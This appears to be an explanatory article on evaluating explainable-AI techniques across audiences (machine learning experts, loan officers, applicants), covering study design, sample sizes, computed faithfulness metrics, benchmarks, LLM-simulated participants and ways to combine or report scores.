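A shared control condition is fair only if it is equally uninformative for both audiences. An expert may notice that a chart is meaningless and ignore it, while a non-technical user tries to follow it and gets more answers wrong. Ehsan and colleagues' robot that only announced its actions was an unequal control because people without an AI background valued the announcements. A no-explanation group in each audience would reveal this problem. If experts score 75% with or without the empty explanation, but non-technical users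 score 62% with it and 67% without it, the empty explanation has lowered non-technical users' scores, and T's real benefit to them is closer to five points than ten.

### Random assignment, sample size and the interaction

Researchers should assign people at random to S, T or the baseline, separately within each audience. If people chose for themselves, those comfortable with charts might pick the technique with more charts and do well because of that comfort. Assigning within each audience also avoids a chance split that puts most of the experts in one group.

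Researchers can't assign expertise at random, so the experts may also be younger, better paid or more interested in the task than the non-technical users. A randomized experiment can show that S works better than T for the experts in the study, but it can't show that their training is the reason. Recording age, education and experience with charts would help rule out some other explanations.

The claim that the better technique depends on the audience requires its own statistical test, called a test of the interaction. It compares T's lead over S in the two audiences:

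interaction = (72 − 66) − (80 − 87) = 6 − (−7) = 13 points

The baseline cancels out of this calculation. It is still necessary for finding out whether either technique helps at all.

A common mistake is to test each audience separately and conclude that they differ because only one result is statistically significant. *Beyond Satisfaction* found that useful explanations did significantly better than empty ones on test errors, but not significantly better than no explanation. It would be a similar mistake to infer from this that empty explanations were worse than none, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between them.

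The number of participants depends on the size of the gap and on how much individual scores vary. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% level, the approximate number of people per group is:

for two groups: n = 2 × (2.8 × 15 ÷ gap)²

for the interaction: n = 4 × (2.8 × 15 ÷ gap)²

The interaction needs a larger multiplier because it combines four averages, each with its own error.

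| Question | Gap | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does T's lead over S differ between the audiences? | 13 points | 42 |
| Is S better than T for experts? | 7 points | 72 |
| Is T better than S for non-technical users? | 6 points | 98 |
| Does T help experts at all? | 5 points | 142 |
| Does S help non-technical users at all? | 4 points | 221 |

With 42 people in each of the six groups, 252 in total, the lender could probably establish that the audiences differ. It might still not know which technique is better for each audience, because an interaction can also arise when the same technique is better for both, but by different margins. To recommend S for experts and T for non-technical users, the lender also needs the second and third comparisons, and therefore about 98 people per group.

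The interaction is relatively easy to detect here only because T leads in one group and S leads in the other. If T led by six points among non-technical users and by two among experts, the interaction would be four points, and the lender would need about 441 people per group. Such an interaction can also depend on the formula, since two groups can have equal ratios but unequal differences. Researchers should therefore choose the formula before they see the results. A reversal like the one in the example doesn't depend on the formula, because S beats T among experts by every formula.

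The sample size is the number of people. If 252 people each answer 20 questions, the sample size is 252, not 5,040, because answers from the same person tend to resemble one another. Treating the answers as independent would make chance differences look reliable. Selbæk and Hammer avoided the same error in their computed comparison. Many of their 2,000 combinations of dataset, model and data split shared the same data, so they averaged the results to one value per dataset before testing.

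Few researchers can recruit hundreds of machine learning experts. A study needs fewer people if each person uses both techniques, because differences in individual ability largely cancel out. If people's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the lender would need only about 21 people per audience to detect the 13-point interaction, instead of 84 split between S and T. But people remember what they learned from the first technique when they use the second. The lender could reduce this carryover by using a different loan model for each technique and randomising both the order of the techniques and which model is paired with each.

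## Comparing explanation techniques for more than one audience

The invented lender needed about 98 people in each of six groups to recommend technique S to machine learning experts and technique T to non-technical users. Adding loan officers as a third audience would make the study 50% larger. Computed indicators cost almost nothing, so developers could save a lot of money if they predicted how people respond to an explanation.

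### Whether computed scores can stand in for people

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested this for counterfactual explanations in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026). They trained models on three public datasets about edible mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, then chose 85 counterfactuals and calculated seven metrics for each.

| Metric | What it measures |
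|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many inputs change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from the new case to the five nearest training cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed inputs are to one another |
| Oracle score | How confidently the model and a second, separately trained model both put the new case in the target class |
| Trust score | How much nearer the new case is to training cases of its own class than to those of any other class |
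| Completeness | How much of the importance of SHAP's top five inputs belongs to the inputs that change |

The researchers recruited 167 people online. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals on whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. About 24 people rated each counterfactual. Answers to the five questions were closely related (alpha 0.88), so the researchers averaged them into an overall quality score.

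Only the trust score correlated significantly with overall quality across all 85 counterfactuals (r = 0.31), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

Some of those figures may be near zero because stronger relationships in different datasets cancelled out. For mushrooms, diversity and three other metrics correlated negatively with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, diversity and two other metrics correlated positively, from 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted small changes in the mushroom explanations and richer explanations of obesity. However, participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), and the researchers don't report reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, people's preferences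 were the opposite. Either way, a developer couldn't apply the same rule about diversity to both the mushroom and obesity datasets.

Combining the metrics didn't help. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and on average every kind they reported predicted the ratings of new explanations worse than guessing the mean rating. In their detailed example, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best result (R² = 0.33) used three metrics, and adding more made the predictions worse. This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it sounds, because with only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, a model with seven metrics will fit chance patterns even if the metrics are informative.

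The small samples also meant that the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more, within each dataset. The results still cast doubt on using any one metric to replace people, but the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Individual raters also agreed poorly with one another, and noisy ratings weaken any correlation. Liedeker and colleagues describe their participants as lay users, although the participants rated their own machine learning experience at 2.67 on average on a scale from 1 to 4. The study did not test their knowledge of mushrooms or medicine, so the results can't be extended to mycologists or doctors.

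Earlier evidence about heatmaps supports this. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) compared three heatmap techniques using photographs of happy and angry faces. Sixty-two people on Mechanical Turk saw only the pixels that a technique ranked highest, starting with 5% of the picture and increasing to 60%, and named the emotion or answered "I don't know". They were most accurate with guided backpropagation and least accurate with the plain gradient. The study also measured how well the model predicted the emotion from the same masked photographs, a common kind of computed indicator. None of the three techniques was clearly best on this measure.

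The comparison put the computed indicator at a disadvantage, though. The model identified the emotion in only 59% of the 114 unmasked faces, while always answering "happy" would have been right 61% of the time. A model that performs this poorly on whole faces is an unreliable guide to which parts of the face are informative. The human task also had little to do with the model, since a heatmap that highlighted the eyes and mouth would help people name the emotion even if the model used neither.

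When the model was wrong, people tended to make the same mistake more often with guided backpropagation, the technique that helped them most overall. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as people following the model. But the screen showed only the masked photograph and the answer buttons. People also chose "I don't know" less often with this technique, so they may have been more willing to guess.

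People can approve of a false explanation, so a computed indicator isn't necessarily wrong when it matches their opinions poorly. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) argue against relying on human acceptance alone. They cite the photocopier experiment, in which people accepted an empty reason, and warn that people can come to trust a system that isn't trustworthy. The counterfactual study couldn't test whether people noticed false explanations, because the researchers used only counterfactuals that changed the model's prediction.

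Faithfulness tests measure whether an explanation is true of the model, while tests with people measure whether it helps them. Colin and colleagues found that more faithful heatmaps were no more useful to people, which is a reason to run both kinds of test.

### What benchmarks compare

A benchmark applies the same indicators to several techniques on the same models and data. Verma, Lahiri and colleagues (2021) complained in *Pitfalls of Explainable ML*, from experience in industry, that the field had no agreed metric or standard benchmark. They pointed out that image recognition had advanced quickly once researchers shared a benchmark, ImageNet.

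Toolkits soon made comparisons easier to repeat. OpenXAI, from 2022, offered public leaderboards, and Quantus, described in a 2023 paper, has 27 metrics in six groups. But in the M4 benchmark of 2023, as Liedeker and colleagues summarise it, common faithfulness measures correlated only weakly and could rank techniques in contradictory ways.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses Quantus to compare three techniques on 32 datasets. The techniques are LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time with its average value and measures how much the output changes. The table averages the results over ten bands of model accuracy, for cases that all the models classified correctly.

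| Indicator | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.42 | **0.88** |
| Selectivity, another faithfulness measure (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.52 | **0.50** |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | **0.22** | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Max-sensitivity (lower is better) | **0.32** | 2.06 | 1.99 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 3.26 | 3.45 | **2.05** |

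Feature ablation has a large lead on the first measure partly because both the technique and the measure change inputs and record the effect on the output. Pereira and colleagues suspect this too, and consider selectivity the fairer measure for ablation, but the three techniques score almost the same on it. They attribute LIME's erratic faithfulness to the size of the neighbourhood it samples. Kernel SHAP had only 200 samples per explanation, on datasets with up to 1,776 inputs, which may be one reason its explanations were unstable. Other settings for LIME and SHAP might therefore change the order of the techniques.

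A ranking can also change with the type of model. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) compared 13 heatmap techniques on eight image-recognition models of different designs. One indicator was how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside a box drawn around the object. The average correlation between the models' rankings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. GradCAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three models but 0.55 on another, below the 0.61 that a random point would get.

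GradCAM's three perfect scores overstated how well its heatmaps matched the object. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the heatmap lay within the object's exact outline, those scores fell from 1.00 to between 0.51 and 0.60. Scores on faithfulness correlation, a widely used measure, did not differ significantly between the techniques (p = 0.57). A lender that retrains its model or switches to a different type should therefore repeat the comparison.

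None of these benchmarks involved people. *A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025), a survey of the field, separates the properties that need human participants from those that don't, and it also builds its benchmark from those that don't. Such a benchmark can narrow a list of techniques, but it can't show which one suits loan officers and which suits applicants.

### Language models in place of participants

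Some researchers now use language models to simulate study participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published human studies to test whether each of 14 language models that can also read images ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The table gives the average rank correlation across the models.

| Task | People in the original study | Average correlation | 95% interval |
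|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a model by editing its training data | 70 healthcare professionals | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.64 |
| Learn from explanations, then predict new cases | Non-experts | 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.82 |
| Classify cases with an AI's advice | Non-experts | 0.67 | 0.44 to 0.80 |
| Rate willingness to act on advice after a loan refusal | Non-experts | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.54 |
| Rate interest in a recommended film | Non-experts | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.77 |

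The overall average was 0.65, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 0.88. These figures are encouraging but easy to overrate, because the first three tasks each compared only three conditions. A random ordering of three conditions would correlate positively with the human ranking half of the time and perfectly one time in six. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human rankings, although some differences between conditions in the human studies were small.

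Kenny and colleagues explain that a simulated ranking can be wrong when a language model overrates some explanations more than others. If it overrates them all by similar amounts, the ranking can still be correct. Suppose that non-technical users predict the lender's decisions correctly 66% of the time with technique S and 72% with technique T. If a simulated user scores 9 points too high with S and 2 points too high with T, the results are 75% and 74%, and S appears better. Simulation is therefore least reliable for ranking techniques when the real difference between them is small. The researchers recommend simulation as a supplement to user tests.

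Language models were not checked against experts and lay people separately, as comparing audiences requires. Only one of the five studies involved professionals, and its task was unlike the other four. On that task, two of the Claude models had a correlation of −0.50. No study gave the same explanations to both groups, so nobody knows whether a language model would reproduce a result such as technique S doing best with experts and technique T doing best with non-technical users.

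*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) recommends testing explanations on simulated users with different personas, with another language model judging whether each explanation suits its persona. The paper argues that testing with real people isn't feasible across so many audiences and tasks, but acknowledges doubts about whether simulations can validly replace them. Outside explainable AI, Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o, by then an old model, didn't accurately simulate 30 people.

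Language models are also used as judges to score explanations directly. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. Those in industry said that automated judges were almost always their default for evaluating open-ended text, but participants found the scores hard to interpret and verify. One professor described the sensible compromise of collecting human judgements on a small subset and comparing them with the automated scores. To compare audiences, researchers would need a separate set of human judgements from each audience.

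A language model can also generate the questions for a test while the explained model supplies the answers. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* with programs that play a survival game. A language model read an explanation of a program's behaviour and made five predictions from it, such as what the program would do if it had no iron. The researchers then ran the program in each altered situation and counted the correct predictions.

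Explanations that a language model wrote without explanation tools scored 0.99 for fluency but 0.14 for faithfulness on this test. When the researchers had the language model check its claims against the program before answering, faithfulness rose to 0.46 and fluency fell slightly to 0.97. They didn't test whether the improved explanations helped people.

The method is less reliable on familiar subjects. On well-known data about diabetes, credit and reoffending, explanations written without tools scored 0.74, where guessing would score 0.50. The language model probably knew enough about those subjects to predict what an ordinary classifier would do. A lender using this test should therefore include cases in which its model's predictions go against common sense.

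### An indicator set for each audience

Gilpin and colleagues describe what different groups need from the same medical system. Engineers need explanations that help them debug it. Doctors want to see the relevant factors in order of concern and how the prognosis changes if those factors change. Patients need help assessing a risk and deciding what to do. One test can't cover all these needs, so each audience needs its own indicators.

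Suppose the lender now has a larger model with dozens of inputs. Techniques S and T both give every input a number and identify a change that would lead to approval. The baseline is a non-informative explanation. All the numbers in the table, including the minimums, are invented, and bold marks the better technique on each test with people.

| Audience | Indicator | Baseline | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
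| Machine learning experts | Faithfulness: the forecast score is within 0.05 of the model's (minimum 90%) | – | 96% | 91% |
| | Model's decisions predicted correctly | 75% | **87%** | 80% |
| | Planted faults found | 30% | **55%** | 40% |
| Loan officers (domain experts) | Faithfulness: the named inputs move the score as stated (minimum 95%) | – | 98% | 97% |
| | Wrong advice accepted (lower is better) | 60% | **50%** | 55% |
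| | Correct advice rejected (lower is better) | 15% | 15% | **10%** |
| Refused applicants (non-technical users) | Faithfulness: the named change leads to approval (minimum 99%) | – | 100% | 99% |
| | Applicants who can name a change that would work | 40% | 52% | **70%** |
| | Applicants who are confident but wrong (lower is better) | 20% | 22% | **12%** |

Each faithfulness test checks the kind of claim that its audience will act on. An expert reads the numbers as a forecast, so the lender alters the inputs and compares the forecast with the model's actual score. An officer needs to know which facts counted for or against an applicant. An applicant will try to make the change that the explanation names, so the lender makes that change in the file and reruns the model. Because different faithfulness measures can favour different explanations, the lender should choose these tests before seeing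 any results.

The minimum is highest for applicants because they have the least chance of noticing an error. An expert can rerun the model, and an officer can at least compare the explanation with the file. No standard sets these percentages, so the lender would have to justify them by the harm a false explanation could do.

Satisfaction can be an additional rating for each audience, but it shouldn't make up for a failure on another indicator.

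### Four ways to combine the results

The lender could calculate a weighted sum, but it would first have to put the results on one scale. One option is the normalised gain, which is the share of the baseline's errors that a technique removes. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice are correct, the officers make 24 mistakes with the baseline, 22 with S and 19 with T. The table uses one main result for each audience.

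| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' predictions | **0.48** | 0.20 |
| Officers' decisions | 0.08 | **0.21** |
| Applicants' named changes | 0.20 | **0.50** |
| Weighted sum, each audience one third | 0.25 | **0.30** |
| Weighted sum, experts 60% and the others 20% each | **0.34** | 0.26 |

Technique T has the higher total score if every audience counts equally, and S does if experts count for 60%. If the other audiences split the remaining weight evenly, S overtakes T when the experts' share passes about 43%. The results don't show whether that share should be 40% or 45%. A lender that preferred S could also choose the weights after seeing the scores and report only the total.

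Weights are easier to defend when they come from known costs. Suppose that all the wrong advice is to approve borrowers who will default, and that all the correct advice officers reject is to approve borrowers who would repay. With S, officers accept 10 pieces of wrong advice and reject 12 correct ones. With T, they accept 11 and reject 8. If a default costs £5,000 and a lost customer £1,000, the losses are £62,000 with S and £63,000 with T. If a default costs £3,000 instead, the losses are £42,000 with S and £41,000 with T. Which technique is better still depends on the weights, but the lender can find these weights in its accounts, whereas it has no comparable way to weigh an applicant's understanding against an engineer's.

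Averaging ranks requires no common scale. T ranks first with two audiences and second with one, so its average rank is 1.33, against 1.67 for S. But this method ignores the size of each lead. In Pereira and colleagues' results, a lead of 0.01 on selectivity counts as much as a lead of 0.46 on the faithfulness estimate. Averaging the five ranks puts feature ablation first (1.4), LIME second (1.8) and Kernel SHAP last (2.8), even though Kernel SHAP's faithfulness estimate is three times LIME's. LIME benefits because two of the five indicators measure stability, so stability counts twice.

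Adding techniques that would never win can also change the rank averages. Suppose the lender tests two more techniques, and both rank between S and T with the experts but below S and T with the other audiences. T falls from second to fourth with the experts, which raises its average rank to 2.00. S still averages 1.67, so it now wins, although neither S nor T has changed.

Setting a minimum score for each measure prevents high scores on some measures from obscuring a dangerously low score on another. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations written without tools scored 0.14 for faithfulness, 0.85 for informativeness, 0.98 for relevance and 0.99 for fluency. Their average score is a respectable 0.74, even though they are mostly wrong about the program. Any reasonable minimum for faithfulness would exclude them.

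With a threshold, however, 91% can pass while 89% fails, so the measurement has to be precise. If the lender checked T's forecasts on only 100 altered cases and got 91%, the true figure could be from about 84% to 95%. With 10,000 altered cases, the margin of error is less than one percentage point. Computed tests are practical at that scale but tests with people are not, so a strict cut-off suits tests with people less well. Several techniques may also pass, as S and T do here.

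The last option is a profile, which reports every indicator and no total. It is the most informative of the four, and it sometimes lets the reader choose without weights, because one technique is at least as good as the other on every indicator. S is better than T on every indicator for the experts, and T is better than S on both tests with applicants. For the officers, the profile shows a trade-off between two kinds of mistake, which the lender can resolve by comparing what each kind costs it.

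Hossain and colleagues give a real example of how a combined score can hide an explanation's faults. A model looked at a picture of a cow and a sheep and wrongly called their relationship symbiotic instead of competitive. Its explanation scored 1.00 for mentioning relevant things in the picture, 0.33 for making claims the picture supported, and 0.48 for favouring its own answer over the alternatives. The average, 0.60, would not show that the explanation was thorough about the animals but wrong about their relationship.

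The researchers built an interactive display of these three scores and tested it with 16 people with experience developing or evaluating machine learning. Using the display, participants flagged an average of 2.4 possible problems in ten minutes, compared with 1.7 using a spreadsheet. This result supports interactive filters more than profiles, because the spreadsheet also listed the three scores separately.

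### One shared score or separate profiles

The main arguments for a single score are practical. Buyers have to choose, and a long profile leaves the hardest judgement to them, though they may be the least able to make it. A shared score also limits selective reporting, since a developer with nine indicators can nearly always advertise one that looks good. Verma and colleagues' comparison with ImageNet supports using a single score, because one visible target can focus a field's effort.

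The comparison with ImageNet has a weakness, because ImageNet's labels don't depend on who is using the model, while the right explanation depends on its audience. In the example, choosing a technique by a single score would leave either the experts or the applicants with a worse one, depending on the weights. Developers would also have a reason to improve results for whichever audience had the largest weight.

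Separate profiles also have drawbacks. A lender that uses S for its engineers and T for its applicants has to maintain both. The two techniques may also give different reasons for the same refusal, which would be awkward if the applicant complained and an engineer had to investigate. The lender could reduce this risk by checking that the main reason in T's notice also has a large share in S's chart, and having someone examine the cases where it doesn't.

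On balance, separate profiles are the better default, with the minimums applied first. Naming one main indicator for each audience before the study begins prevents most selective reporting. A total makes sense within one audience when the costs of mistakes are known, as they are for the loan officers. If the lender can use only one technique for everybody, it should publish the weights it used and the weights at which a different technique would win.

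### Fact sheets and labels

A buyer also needs to know what a score applies to. In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed a standard five-part document to accompany every explanation technique.

| Part | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Functional | Which types of model and data the technique works with |
| Operational | Who the explanation is for and what they need to know already |
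| Usability | Whether the explanation is brief and suggests something the person can do |
| Safety | How much the explanation reveals about the model or its training data |
| Validation | Which user studies or artificial tests support the technique |

The entry on audience distinguishes knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the subject, so a sheet can record that a chart suits engineers but not doctors. Sokol and Flach also recommend giving each sheet a version number and stating whether an entry describes the method in theory or a particular implementation. Such detail matters for the tabular benchmark because its LIME result applies to only one neighbourhood size.

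*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a narrower checklist of ten items for attribution studies, covering the question, the method and the evidence. One item is for researchers to state what counts as a feature. A chart that treats "credit history" as one input can't be compared directly with a chart that splits it into late payments, account age and recent inquiries.

A fact sheet is written for people who choose techniques, and few loan officers would read one. The lender could condense the results for each audience into a short label. A label for technique T might read as follows, using the invented numbers above.

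| Label for technique T | |
|---|---|
| Intended reader | Refused applicants with no training in machine learning or lending |
| Purpose | Finding a change that would lead to approval |
| Faithfulness | The named change led to approval in 99% of cases (minimum 99%) |
| Result with people | 70% named a change that would work, against 40% with a non-informative explanation |
| Main risk | 12% were confident but wrong |
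| Not tested for | Finding errors in a credit file |
| Valid for | The current version of the lending model |

The last line states when the label expires. When the lender retrains its model, it can repeat the faithfulness test in minutes. It would need to repeat the test with applicants only if the explanations had changed in content or form, for example by naming inputs that applicants had never seen.
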